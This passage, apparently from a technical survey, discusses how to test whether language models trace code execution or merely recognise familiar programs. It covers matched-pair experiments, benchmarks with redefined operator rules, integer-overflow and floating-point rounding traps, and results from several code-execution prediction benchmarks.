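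La Malfa and colleagues tried this on the Fibonacci and Padovan functions. The least probable tokens in the two functions overlapped, so the score could not distinguish the famous Fibonacci function from the obscure Padovan one. They attribute this to code being much more structured than prose. A rare word in an encyclopedia article may be a name that only a model trained on the article would predict. The improbable tokens in a short function are more likely to reflect arbitrary choices that have little to do with whether the function is famous.

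The probabilities were more useful at the point where the two functions diverge. When GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, a version built to continue text, was completing the Padovan function, its third most likely next token would have turned the function into Fibonacci. The familiar program was influencing the model's predictions, even though the detector did not detect it.

### Reversion to the familiar answer

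The models in the matched-pair experiment are now old. Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025, including three reasoning models. They also replaced handmade variants with an automatic procedure. A script applies every edit of a few simple kinds, one at a time, such as changing + to −, < to <=, `and` to `or`, `continue` to `break`, or 1 to 0. It discards any version that crashes or gives the original output. From the rest, it keeps the version whose set of executed lines is most similar to the original's. This last step prevents an edit from making the program trivially easy, for example by ending it on the second line.

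The researchers applied the procedure to familiar and obscure programs. The familiar ones were 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, which GPT-4o wrote. The obscure ones were 100 programs that the researchers sampled at random from a small list-processing language and translated into Python. Each program came with three inputs. Besides accuracy, the study measures reversion, which is how often a model gives the original program's output when it has the altered program in front of it. Five of the ten models show the trend (all figures are percentages):

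| Model | Familiar: original correct | Familiar: altered correct | Familiar: reversion | Obscure: original correct | Obscure: altered correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

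The edits do not make programs harder in general, because the same kinds of edit made almost no difference on obscure programs. DeepSeek-Coder 33B's score fell by 54 points when familiar programs were edited, but by less than one point when obscure ones were.

Reversion also shows what went wrong. Most of the errors that DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-4o made on altered familiar programs were the exact output of the original. A model that got lost in a harder calculation would rarely land on that particular answer. (The reversion figures leave out programs with yes-or-no outputs, where any wrong answer would count as reversion.)

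The recognition shortcut is a better explanation for those outputs than recall. GPT-4o made up the test inputs for this study, so few of the exact outputs are likely to have been in any model's training data. A model that recognizes that a function searches a sorted list can work out what the search should return for a new list.

Alternatively, the model may have overlooked the edit and correctly simulated the original program, which would produce the same wrong answer as the recognition shortcut. Reversion on the obscure programs was below 8 percent for every model, so the models evidently did not overlook small edits in all code. If they overlooked them only in familiar code, as people overlook misprints in well-known phrases, familiarity still caused the error, but the model may have computed its answer rather than recalled it.

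The three reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and QwQ-32B, lost at most 4.3 points on the altered familiar programs, so they could clearly work out what those programs do. Their results on the originals are harder to interpret, because a model that can trace a program may still take a shortcut, such as recalling the answer.

A second experiment suggests that these models treat familiar programs differently. The researchers showed each model both versions of a program, without mentioning that one was altered, and asked it to choose the one it was more confident about and predict that program's output. o3-mini chose the original 97.4 percent of the time when the program was familiar and 50.8 percent of the time, close to chance, when it was obscure. Familiarity still affected o3-mini's choices, even though it no longer affected its accuracy. A model that passes both halves of a matched pair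 has shown it can compute the altered output, but it may have reached the original output by a shortcut.

The study also used solutions to programming contests from before and after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-4o was right on 91.2 percent of the originals and 77.9 percent of the altered versions from the earlier contests, and on 89.4 and 79.6 percent from the later ones. Having seen the solutions in training cannot explain the gap of nearly 10 points on the later contests. Yang and colleagues suggest that new contest code reuses common patterns, which would make it familiar even to a model that has never seen it. Choosing recent programs therefore protects well against recalled outputs but poorly against the recognition shortcut.

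### The arithmetic of matched pairs

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 matched pairs. The model is right on both programs in 50 pairs and wrong on both in 12. In 34 pairs it is right only on the original, and in 4 only on the variant. Its accuracy is therefore 84 percent on the originals and 54 percent on the variants, a fall of 30 points.

The evidence that the alteration matters comes from the 38 pairs with one right and one wrong answer. If the alteration made no difference, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour the variant as the original, like 38 tosses of a fair coin. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the counts are from an even split:

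(34 − 4)² / (34 + 4) = 900 / 38 ≈ 23.7

By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20, and a split at least as uneven as 34 to 4 would occur about six times in ten million. The fall is also large in practical terms, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 41 points.

This result rules out luck, but the variants may be harder than the originals. To check, the tester makes the same kinds of edit to 100 obscure programs. If accuracy on those falls by 8 points, the edits probably account for about 8 of the 30 points, and familiarity could explain the other 22.

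The 22-point figure is less certain than the 30-point figure because it combines the chance variation of two experiments. If the 8 points come from 12 obscure pairs where the model was right only on the original and 4 where it was right only on the variant, the confidence interval for the remaining 22 points runs from about 9 to 35. Familiarity very probably has some effect, but that effect could be modest or large.

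Subtracting the two falls also assumes that an edit lowers accuracy by the same number of points whatever the starting accuracy, which may not be true. If the model started at 50 percent on the obscure programs, a fall of 8 points means it lost 16 percent of its correct answers. The same proportional loss would lower accuracy on the familiar programs from 84 to about 71 percent, leaving about 17 points attributable to familiarity. A tester can reduce this problem by choosing obscure programs on which the model starts at about the same accuracy as on the familiar ones.

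The pairs also need to be independent. In Yang and colleagues' study, each list program has three inputs, and a model that misreads an edit will probably misread it for all three. Counting these as three separate pairs would make the result look more certain than it is, so a tester with such data should treat each program as one unit.

### New rules for familiar symbols

The rules mentioned earlier, under which + means subtraction, come from PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark that Thimmaiah and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Its programs are written in a small C-like language with whole-number variables, arithmetic, comparisons, if-else statements and while loops, but no functions or lists. Each prompt contains the program and a complete set of formal rules for executing it, and the main task is to give the final value of every variable.

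One version of the rules has 78 entries, each describing a single small step. Rule 9 covers addition:

```
    v3 = v1 + v2
---------------------
⟨v1 + v2, σ, χ⟩ → v3
```

The part below the line describes the step, and the part above gives the condition for taking it. v1 and v2 are numbers, σ is the program state, and χ records which loops are running. The plus sign below the line is a symbol in the program, while the one above means ordinary addition. So when the program has a plus sign between two numbers, the rule replaces the expression with their sum.

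Take the line `ans = (a + b)`, with a = 10 and b = 23:

1. Rule 7 allows a step on the left side of the plus sign, and Rule 1 looks up a. The expression becomes 10 + b.
2. Rule 8 allows a step on the right side, and Rule 1 looks up b. The expression becomes 10 + 23.
3. Rule 9 replaces 10 + 23 with 33.
4. Rule 5 stores 33 in `ans`. (Rule 4 is what allows the earlier steps to take place inside an assignment.)

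The researchers can change the meaning of the plus sign by changing only the condition above the line, to v3 = v1 − v2. The same code then gives −13.

PLSemanticsBench changes the rules in two ways. One swaps the meanings of familiar symbols, exchanging + with −, * with /, < with >, == with !=, and "and" with "or". The other replaces operators and keywords with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen, and gives each letter the ordinary meaning of the symbol it replaces. Comparing results on the two helps separate two causes of failure, because a model that is bad at following written rules should struggle with both, while one that can follow them but tends to fall back on the symbols' usual meanings should do worse with the swapped symbols.

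The researchers tested 11 models: four conventional ones, each with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and seven reasoning models. The simplest of the three program sets consists of 162 short programs that the researchers adapted by hand from public coding problems, with random strings as variable names. These are some of the results on that set, as percentages of programs with every final value correct:

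| Model | Ordinary rules | Swapped symbols | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning step by step | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

The paper's abstract reports accuracy of up to 90 percent under ordinary rules and drops of 40 to 60 points under changed rules or with more complex programs, but the full results vary more. Several models scored 98 to 100 percent under ordinary rules. Swapping symbols lowered accuracy by 92 points for one version of DeepSeek-R1 and by one point for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newest models in the study, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. More capable models have appeared since, so these scores probably understate what the best models can now do.

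Swapped symbols hurt most models far more than unfamiliar ones did, which points to interference from habit. Two checks make other explanations less likely. In a multiple-choice test, most models matched rules to plain descriptions of them almost perfectly, so they could read the notation. The researchers also suspected that models might split the rare letters into many tokens and lose track of them, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy did not improve when they reran it with new symbols that each took up one token.

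Scores also depend on how the rules are written. The benchmark includes a second version of the rules, written in the K framework for defining programming languages, which uses fewer, larger steps. With swapped symbols, QwQ scored 71 percent under the K rules and 7 percent under the small-step rules, although the symbols had the same new meanings in both. By contrast, o3-mini did better under the small-step rules, scoring 63 percent compared with 41 percent under the K rules. A single score under changed rules is therefore a poor measure of how strongly habit affects a model.

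### What a failure under new rules means

A model that treats + as addition after being told it means subtraction has not followed the rules, but it may still have simulated the program, carrying out each step correctly under the usual meaning. A tester can check for this by running the program under the ordinary rules and comparing the result with the model's answer. If they match, the model either simulated the program under those rules or recognised it and recalled the usual result. Recall is unlikely if the model can't have seen the program before.

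PLSemanticsBench includes 165 such programs made by a random generator. Their median length is 794 lines, compared with 19 for the handmade ones. Given small-step rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69 percent on the random programs when the symbols had their ordinary meanings and 39 percent when the symbols were swapped. GPT-5-mini fell from 55 to 17 percent. The models cannot have recalled the outputs of these programs, and the programs have no purpose to recognise, so the usual meanings of the symbols must have interfered with the calculation itself.

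The third set contains 165 contest solutions that a language model translated into the small language. They take about as many steps to execute as the random programs (a median of 180 versus 190), but Gemini's score on them fell only from 94 to 87 percent. The number of steps therefore can't explain its much larger fall on the random programs. Those have far more deeply nested code and longer expressions, which give a model more chances to revert to an old habit.

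Habit can interfere even when a model has little to trace. In another task, the models saw one statement and the program state before it, and had to list the rules that apply. Under the K rules, o3-mini's accuracy fell from 93 to 65 percent when the symbols were swapped, while Gemini's went from 99 to 98 percent.

The hardest task was to write out the full execution trace, with every rule and program state in order. Only four models got any traces completely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 35 percent, with changed symbols, and a slightly lower score, 32 percent, under the ordinary rules. Low scores on this task therefore mostly reflect the difficulty of writing a long trace without an error.

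Success under swapped symbols can also be ambiguous. The benchmark's prompt contains an example that adds 10 and 23, and a template fills in whichever symbol currently means addition. With swapped symbols, the line reads `ans = a - b`, and the correct answer is still 33. In one passage, Thimmaiah and colleagues describe the programs as identical under all the rules, but elsewhere they refer to "transformed" programs, which suggests that they rewrote the test programs in the same way. If so, the correct outputs never changed, and a model could recognise a familiar algorithm behind the odd symbols and give the right answer without following the rules. This concern applies mainly to the handmade programs, which come from well-known public problems. A tester can avoid it by leaving the program's text unchanged, so that the new rules alter its output.

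In a follow-up study in October 2026, Marinov and colleagues tested whether the models fail because the tasks are too long. They asked open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Ministral families the simpler question of whether a program runs successfully and, if not, which rule it breaks. They took 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty versions of each. The faults were a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and an undeclared variable.

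Accuracy still fell under changed rules, but here unfamiliar symbols seemed to lower it more than swapped ones. On the handmade programs, the median fall was 32 points with unfamiliar symbols and 19 with swapped ones, the reverse of the pattern in PLSemanticsBench. The faults probably explain much of the difference. Two of the five faults involve the keywords `break` and `continue`, which the unfamiliar symbols replace but the swap leaves unchanged. The swap changes only one of the operators involved in the faults, the division sign.

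Division by zero accounts for 16.7 percent of the programs. When the symbols were swapped, the three best models lost between 18 and 27 points, not much more than if they had missed every division by zero and got everything else right. The researchers also found that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap. A fall of 20 points could therefore mean that a model ignores the new rules almost every time they affect the answer. To measure how well a model follows new rules, a tester should count only the questions whose correct answer depends on them.

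## Overflow, wraparound and rounding as tests

A tester doesn't always have to invent new rules to make a familiar program print an unfamiliar result. Ordinary computer arithmetic already differs from school arithmetic once numbers become too large or need too many digits. This is an advantage, because Marinov and colleagues found that open models fall back on patterns from their training when a prompt changes the language's rules. Here is the Fibonacci program again, this time in Java under Java's normal rules:

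```java
static int f(int n) {
    int a = 0, b = 1;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
        int next = a + b;
        a = b;
        b = next;
    }
    return a;
}
```

The 47th Fibonacci number is 2971215073, but f(47) returns −1323752223. A model that answers 2971215073 has given the Fibonacci number instead of the program's output.

### How integers wrap around

A Java `int` has 32 bits, and Java does not check for overflow while a program runs, as *Tips for making the most of 64-bit architectures* (2023) explains. Thirty-two bits can form 2^32 (4294967296) patterns. In two's complement, the usual way to represent negative numbers, the patterns that start with 0 stand for 0 to 2147483647. A pattern that starts with 1 stands for its ordinary binary value minus 2^32, so these patterns cover −2147483648 to −1.

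The negative Fibonacci number comes about like this:

1. The loop adds the 45th and 46th Fibonacci numbers, 1134903170 and 1836311903, which both fit in an `int`.
2. The sum, 2971215073, takes up all 32 bits, and the first bit is 1.
3. Java therefore reads the pattern as 2971215073 − 4294967296 = −1323752223.

A larger result also loses bits. The factorial 13!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 13, is 6227020800 and takes 33 bits. The computer keeps only the lowest 32, which has the same effect as subtracting 2^32 and gives 1932053504. The first of the remaining bits is 0, so the result is positive and nothing about it looks wrong.

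*Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) gives the rule for reducing a whole number x to w bits. Let u be the remainder when x is divided by 2^w. The result is u if u is less than 2^(w−1), and u − 2^w otherwise.

The 32-bit range contains one more negative number than positive, so −2147483648 has no positive counterpart. *CBMC* (2023) describes a tool for finding errors in C programs and gives an example in which the tool finds that an absolute-value function fails on this one input. In Java, `Math.abs(-2147483648)` returns −2147483648. A model that relies on the function's name would probably give a positive number.

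### Where doubles lose whole numbers

Most languages store numbers with a fractional part in a 64-bit format called a double, and JavaScript also uses it for ordinary whole numbers. A double keeps 53 significant binary digits, so it can hold every whole number up to 2^53, which is 9007199254740992. Between 2^53 and 2^54 it can hold only even numbers, between 2^54 and 2^55 only multiples of 4, and so on.

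The 78th Fibonacci number, 8944394323791464, is just below the limit. The 79th, 14472334024676221, is the first that a double cannot hold exactly. It is odd, so it lies halfway between the doubles ending in 220 and 222. The standard rule for ties picks the double whose last binary digit is 0. Halving the two doubles gives the integers that their 53 binary digits represent, 7236167012338110 and 7236167012338111. The first is even, so the computer stores 14472334024676220.

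The same thing happens sooner in single precision, a 32-bit format. It has 24 significant binary digits and holds every whole number up to 2^24 (16777216) exactly, as *Spec2Weights* (2026) notes in a proof about exact arithmetic. The 37th Fibonacci number, 24157817, is above that limit and rounds to 24157816.

In these rounding tests, unlike the wraparound tests, the textbook answer and the machine's answer differ by only 1, so a slip in the model's arithmetic could turn one into the other. Subtraction can make the difference easier to interpret. In doubles, 14472334024676221 − 14472334024676219 is 0 because both numbers round to 14472334024676220, but a model that ignores rounding will answer 2.

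### What each answer reveals

The test works because the textbook value and the machine's value differ. The model's reply therefore shows which of the two it produced, but not how it produced it.

A model could give 2971215073 because it recalled the 47th Fibonacci number, or because it did all the additions correctly but didn't account for the program's 32-bit integers. *Automatic Repair of Overflowing Expressions with Abstract Interpretation* (2013) opens by observing that programmers, too, tend to forget that machine integers behave differently from mathematical ones. This answer is therefore evidence that the model missed the integer width, but not that it skipped the loop.

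A model can also recall the overflowed or rounded value that the machine produces. Beginners regularly ask online why their Fibonacci program prints negative numbers or why their factorials go wrong after 12!, and their posts include the overflowed values. The best-known rounding result is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.30000000000000004, so a model that reports it gives almost no evidence of having computed it.

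### A two-by-two design

Crossing two changes helps separate these cases. One replaces the famous starting values, 0 and 1, with arbitrary ones, here 418 and 1753. The other removes the overflow. In Java, it is enough to declare `a`, `b`, `next` and the return value as `long`, a 64-bit integer type that easily holds every number in this example. The program then behaves as if its integers were unbounded. Counting the first starting value as term 0, the correct outputs for term 47 are:

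| Starting values | Unbounded (`long`) | 32-bit (`int`) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 2971215073 | −1323752223 |
| 418 and 1753 | 5976118398423 | 1818889687 |

Almost any model should get 2971215073 right with the famous starting values and `long`, so the information is in the other three answers:

| 0 and 1, `int` | 418 and 1753, `long` | 418 and 1753, `int` | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
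| −1323752223 | 5976118398423 | 1818889687 | The model computes and applies the 32-bit limit, or somebody has given it a tool |
| 2971215073 | 5976118398423 | 5976118398423 | It computes but ignores the limit |
| 2971215073 | Wrong | Wrong | It recalls the Fibonacci number |
| −1323752223 | Wrong | Wrong | It recalls the published overflow value too |
| −1323752223 | 5976118398423 | 5976118398423 | It recalls the famous overflow and ignores the limit elsewhere |
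| 2971215073 | 5976118398423 | 1818889687 | It can apply the limit, but the familiar number wins when there is one |

With only the famous `int` program, a tester could not tell a model that computes but ignores the integer limit from one that recalls the Fibonacci number, because both answer 2971215073. The tester also could not detect a model that had memorised −1323752223. Even 5976118398423 doesn't prove that the model followed the loop, because it could have calculated 418 × 1836311903 + 1753 × 2971215073 from two memorised Fibonacci numbers.

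The entries marked "wrong" need a closer look, since a model that tries to trace the loop can also make a mistake. If the model's answer differs from the correct answer by a multiple of 2^32, the model's arithmetic was almost certainly right and only the wrapping went wrong. For example, 5976118398423 exceeds 1818889687 by 1391 × 2^32.

The check can also reveal confusion between signed and unsigned integers. An unsigned 32-bit integer, which has no negative values, can hold 2971215073 without wrapping, so a model that gives this answer may have remembered the width but treated the integer as unsigned. Asking for the 48th Fibonacci number avoids this problem because a 32-bit integer holds 512559680 whether it is signed or unsigned, while the textbook value is 4807526976.

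The four programs also aren't equally hard. The famous sequence first exceeds the 32-bit limit at term 47, so the model has to wrap once. The sequence from 418 and 1753 exceeds it at term 31, and the loop then runs for 16 more terms on wrapped numbers. A model that fails only on this program may be failing because the program is harder. Starting from −47 and 30 makes a fairer comparison, because that sequence also first exceeds the limit at term 47. That term is 2829792749 without the limit and −1465174547 in 32 bits.

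A model can also leave the wrapping until the end, since addition, subtraction and multiplication give the same final result as if the program had wrapped after every step. It could therefore work with the full numbers throughout and get 1818889687 without ever having the correct program state after term 30. Adding a division to the program can reveal this. If a Java program computes 13! in an `int` and then divides by 13, it prints 148619500, because it divides the wrapped number. A model that wraps only at the end gets 12!, or 479001600, which already fits in an `int`, so wrapping doesn't change it.

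One set of four answers is too little evidence that a pattern is typical of the model. A tester needs to try many starting pairs and several terms, and ideally several kinds of program.

### Traps without a single right answer

An overflow question is fair only if the language defines the result. The C standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume it never occurs. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026), which uses language models to check C and C++ code, has them look for integer overflow as a form of undefined behaviour. Suppose a C program tests whether `x + 1 > x` when `x` is 2147483647. The test is false if the compiled program wraps, but an optimising compiler may replace the whole test with "true", because adding 1 always makes a number larger if overflow never occurs. The standard allows both results, so neither answer from a model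 is wrong.

Other languages make different choices:

| Language | What happens when a standard integer overflows |
|---|---|
| Java | It wraps around |
| C, signed | Undefined, though the program often wraps |
| C, unsigned | It wraps around |
| Rust | The program stops in debug mode and normally wraps in release mode |
| Python | Nothing, because integers grow as needed |

*PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code that models write in several languages, recorded more overflow crashes in Rust than in the other languages. The same kind of mistake in C, C++ or Java usually produced a wrong number instead. In Python, the Fibonacci trap works only if the code uses a library with fixed-width integers, such as NumPy.

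The width may also be unclear. *When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (2026) describes a model that treated the C type `time_t` as a 64-bit unsigned integer when analysing code from cURL, a data-transfer program. The C standard specifies neither the type's width nor whether it is signed. If a question leaves out such details, an answer may be wrong only because it is based on a different machine from the one the tester had in mind.

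Results with doubles can depend on the compiler. Take x × y − 1, where x is 0.1 and y is 10. The double for 0.1 is slightly larger than 0.1, so the exact product is slightly larger than 1. If the computer rounds the product before subtracting, the result is 0. Many processors can also multiply and add in one operation that rounds only at the end, which gives about 5.55 × 10^−17. The compiler's settings determine which happens. The results of functions such as logarithms can also differ in the last digits between libraries.

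Finally, the print format can hide the difference between the exact and rounded values. Python displays the double nearest the 79th Fibonacci number as 1.447233402467622e+16. C++ prints 1.44723e+16 by default, whether the value is exact or rounded. The safest approach is to specify the language, version, types and print format, and to discard any program whose output changes between compilers or settings.

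*SURGE* (Lyu, Huang and Liang, 2025), by contrast, includes a section made up only of C++ programs whose output changed with the compiler, the language version or the optimisation level. It scores answers by word overlap, the share of all distinct words in the predicted and actual outputs that appear in both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 12.9 percent when it answered directly and 25.7 percent with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning.

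On questions about changes in optimisation level, reasoning step by step without examples lowered its score from 16.1 to 1.2 percent. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the reasoning added needless complexity. Simulating the source code line by line, however carefully, may also give the wrong output because it misses what the compiler changed.

### What experiments have found

Published experiments that check whether a model wraps an integer when only the variable's type calls for it are hard to find, and the two-by-two design is only a proposed test. Lyu and colleagues report that models reasoned correctly about two's-complement overflow in C++ bit fields (integers whose width the programmer chooses), but they give no count of successes and failures.

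The nearest thing to a direct test comes from research on random numbers. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) gave models the code of a pseudo-random number generator and asked them to work out its output without tools. Such a generator turns a starting number, or seed, into a number that looks random. This one multiplies the seed by 1103515245, adds 12345 and keeps the remainder after division by 2^31. With the seed 42, the sum is 46347652635 and the remainder is 1250496027. To pick a number from 0 to 9, the program returns the remainder's last digit, here 7.

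Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct digit 94.3 percent of the time. Among the open Qwen3 models, accuracy was 21.3 percent with 1.7 billion parameters, 92.6 percent with 4 billion and 97.5 percent with 8 billion. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, or 20 percent for a model that used the fact that an odd seed always gives an even digit. The smallest model scored only slightly above the 20 percent rate.

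These scores show that even fairly small models can do the arithmetic of a wrap, but not that they would notice when one is due, because the generator's code explicitly takes the remainder. The answers are also easier to get right than a full 32-bit number. To find the last digit, a model needs the last digit of the sum and the exact number of times 2^31 goes into the sum, but it can get other digits wrong. A second version of the task asked for a number between 0 and 1 and accepted any answer within 0.01.

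The models did poorly when the task required two random numbers in a row. The first number is usually large, so the second step multiplies two large numbers, and Gu and colleagues traced the failures to that multiplication. A model that handles overflow correctly could therefore still fail a wraparound test that uses repeated multiplication. Tests based on addition, like the Fibonacci program, are less prone to this problem.

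Models also make many numerical errors in ordinary code. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) examined the written reasoning of four models as they predicted the results of Python programs. Numerical mistakes, such as bad sums and miscounted lists, made up nearly half of all failures on valid inputs. These mistakes were about two and a half times as common on extreme inputs, such as very large numbers or empty lists, as on the same number of ordinary inputs.

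Rounding affects one of these cases, in which the program returns the fractional part of 72999331.86348532. The double nearest to this input is slightly larger, so Python prints 0.8634853214025497 rather than the 0.86348532 a reader would expect. Gemini 2.5 Flash got this wrong. It also evaluated −∞ + ∞ as 0, but the correct result is NaN ("not a number", the value doubles use for undefined results).

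The study couldn't test wraparound because its programs were in Python, but one error suggests that models might wrongly apply wraparound to Python programs. Gemini made a mistake when it computed the XOR of 2^64 − 1 and −2^63, an operation that gives 1 wherever two bits differ. In Python, the result is −9223372036854775809, which is too low for a signed 64-bit integer. With 64-bit integers, the same operation gives 9223372036854775807. A model that gives the second answer for a Python program has applied a limit that Python doesn't have.

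The most detailed benchmark of rounding and related problems does not ask for a program's output. Taldir, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*, published in June, gave 17 models 90 short C programs with a total of 1,130 inputs. For each input, the models had to name any of six problems that would occur:

- division by zero
- NaN
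- overflow (for doubles, a result too large for the format)
- underflow (a result too close to zero for full precision)
- cancellation (loss of accuracy when subtracting nearly equal numbers)
- a test of whether two floating-point numbers are equal, which rounding makes unreliable

The study measured performance with the F1 score, which penalises both missed problems and false alarms. A model that finds 90 problems, misses 10 and raises 10 false alarms scores 0.90. The best recent models scored above 0.90 overall. Across all 17 models, the average was 0.83 for division by zero but only 0.65 for underflow and 0.61 for cancellation, which depend more on the sizes of the numbers. Models also tended to miss overflow in the middle of a calculation when the final result was small enough to store. This suggests they would do poorly on wraparound traps, where the overflow often happens well before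 the last line.

The researchers also hid an error in LULESH, a physics simulation, in three ways, each harder to detect than the last. The easiest version computed (a − a)/(a − a), which a model can recognise as 0/0, and therefore NaN, from its form alone. The hardest computed (a + b)/(c + d), with values that made both sums zero. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the error in the easiest version but called the hardest a division by zero, because it missed that the numerator was also zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.0 Flash got all three right.

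A high score on this benchmark doesn't mean that a model can predict the rounded output, because a model can flag a subtraction that will lose accuracy without being able to work out which digits the program will print. The benchmark also labels some programs "no error" even though small rounding errors build up until the result has lost 26 to 62 bits of accuracy. The textbook answer and the machine's answer differ in those programs, but a model that flags them loses points.

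Other work with overflow questions has a similar limitation. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) asks models whether a program can violate certain properties, one of which concerns overflow, but doesn't ask for the resulting value. On programs of 101 to 400 lines, most models missed most violations but still did well on programs without any. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* asks for exact outputs and includes 57 C++ cases. With reasoning on, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 75.7 percent of the questions about 35 of these cases and 81.8 percent of the questions about the other 22. The benchmark doesn't separate arithmetic mistakes from other errors, so it's unclear from the scores whether overflow caused any of the failures.

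## How accurately models trace execution

A model that fails on an altered program may have used a shortcut or made a mistake while tracing the code. To judge which is more likely, a tester needs to know how accurately the model traces code in general. A model that can follow a thousand steps without a mistake is unlikely to make one in a bubble sort with seven comparisons, so a failure there would suggest a shortcut.

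### From synthetic programs to CRUXEval

Zaremba and Sutskever's *Learning to Execute* (2014) was an early study of the problem, using neural networks and synthetic programs. In 2021, Nye and colleagues trained language models to write down the lines a Python function executes and the values it computes before giving the result. This written working, which they called a scratchpad, gave better results than predicting the output directly, as Beck, Gehring and colleagues (2026) recount in *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python*.

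CRUXEval followed in 2024. Gu and colleagues had Code Llama write 102,000 Python functions, each based on one of 69 standard operations on strings, lists or dictionaries. They removed functions that used decimals or needed hard arithmetic, because they wanted problems a good programmer could solve in about a minute without notes. The benchmark uses 800 of the remaining functions, each 3 to 13 lines long. GPT-4 predicted 63 percent of the outputs when it answered directly and 81 percent when it reasoned in writing first.

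Scores soon rose much higher. In September 2025, Meta released its Code World Model, an open model with 32 billion parameters trained partly on execution traces. With reasoning, it predicted 94.3 percent of CRUXEval's outputs correctly, according to *CWM* (2025), the report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team. Tests on short functions no longer distinguish strong models well, so newer tests use longer runs and cover more than the final output.

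### Final outputs and checkpoint states

The October 2026 benchmark *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* does both. Its 400 cases come from 371 Python and C++ programs. Most are solutions to hard programming-contest problems, and 30 are textbook algorithms. Another 30 cases are different inputs to a single routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Each case has four questions:

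- What does the program print on an input that gives a short run?
- What does the same program print on an input that gives a longer run?
- What values do certain variables hold at a set point inside a loop during the longer run?
- What values do they hold just after that loop ends?

The researchers ran the programs to get the correct answers. The models had no tools and saw each question in a fresh session. Four models took part, three of them with reasoning both on and off, which makes seven settings. These are the percentages of correct answers:

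| Setting | Short run | Long run | Inside the loop | After the loop | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning on | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 | 63.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| GLM-5.3, reasoning on | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 55.3 |
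| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning on | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.3 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, "off" was the provider's minimal setting, so the model may still have reasoned a little. The table leaves out 49 of the 11,200 planned answers because the models returned nothing. Counting them as wrong lowers each overall score by at most 0.7 points.

With reasoning on, every model did worse on long runs than on short ones, and worse still on variables. The NetworkX routine was too hard for all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning answered 6 of its 120 questions, and the other settings answered none.

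The comparison between short and long runs is a paired one, because the program's text stays exactly the same. In 2,397 Python pairs, a model was right only on the short run 528 times and right only on the long run 147 times. The four reasoning settings account for 339 and 26 of these. That leaves 189 and 121 for the settings with reasoning off, a much more even split. A model that traced both runs should seldom succeed only on the longer one, so many of the correct answers without reasoning probably came from guesses or shortcuts. (How models compute anything at all without written steps is a separate question.)

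The gap between short and long runs was 15.9 points over all seven settings (95 percent interval 12.1 to 20.1) and 22.8 points over the four reasoning settings (18.0 to 27.9). The intervals come from resampling whole programs, because several pairs can share a program.

The gap is real, but longer runs may not be the cause. A new input can also send the program down different branches, produce larger numbers or require a longer answer, and the researchers ran no controls that changed only the number of loop passes. Unlike the output questions, the questions about variables also add checkpoint code to the program and ask for several values in a structured format, all of which must be right. The researchers did not measure contamination, and they collected only one answer per question from each setting.

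### A thousand steps or one formula

The benchmark's published example is the program mentioned earlier that reads a string of alternating zeros and ones. Its output has a closed formula, so success on the long run does not prove simulation. With shorter variable names, the program's main loop is:

```python
a = b = total = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == "0":
        a, b = 1, a + b
    else:
        a, b = b, a + 1
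    total += b
print(total)
```

The long input is "01" repeated 501 times, which takes 1,002 passes through the loop. But a model can start with a few short inputs:

| Input | Output | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 01 | 2 | 1 × 2 |
| 0101 | 6 | 2 × 3 |
| 010101 | 12 | 3 × 4 |
| 01010101 | 20 | 4 × 5 |

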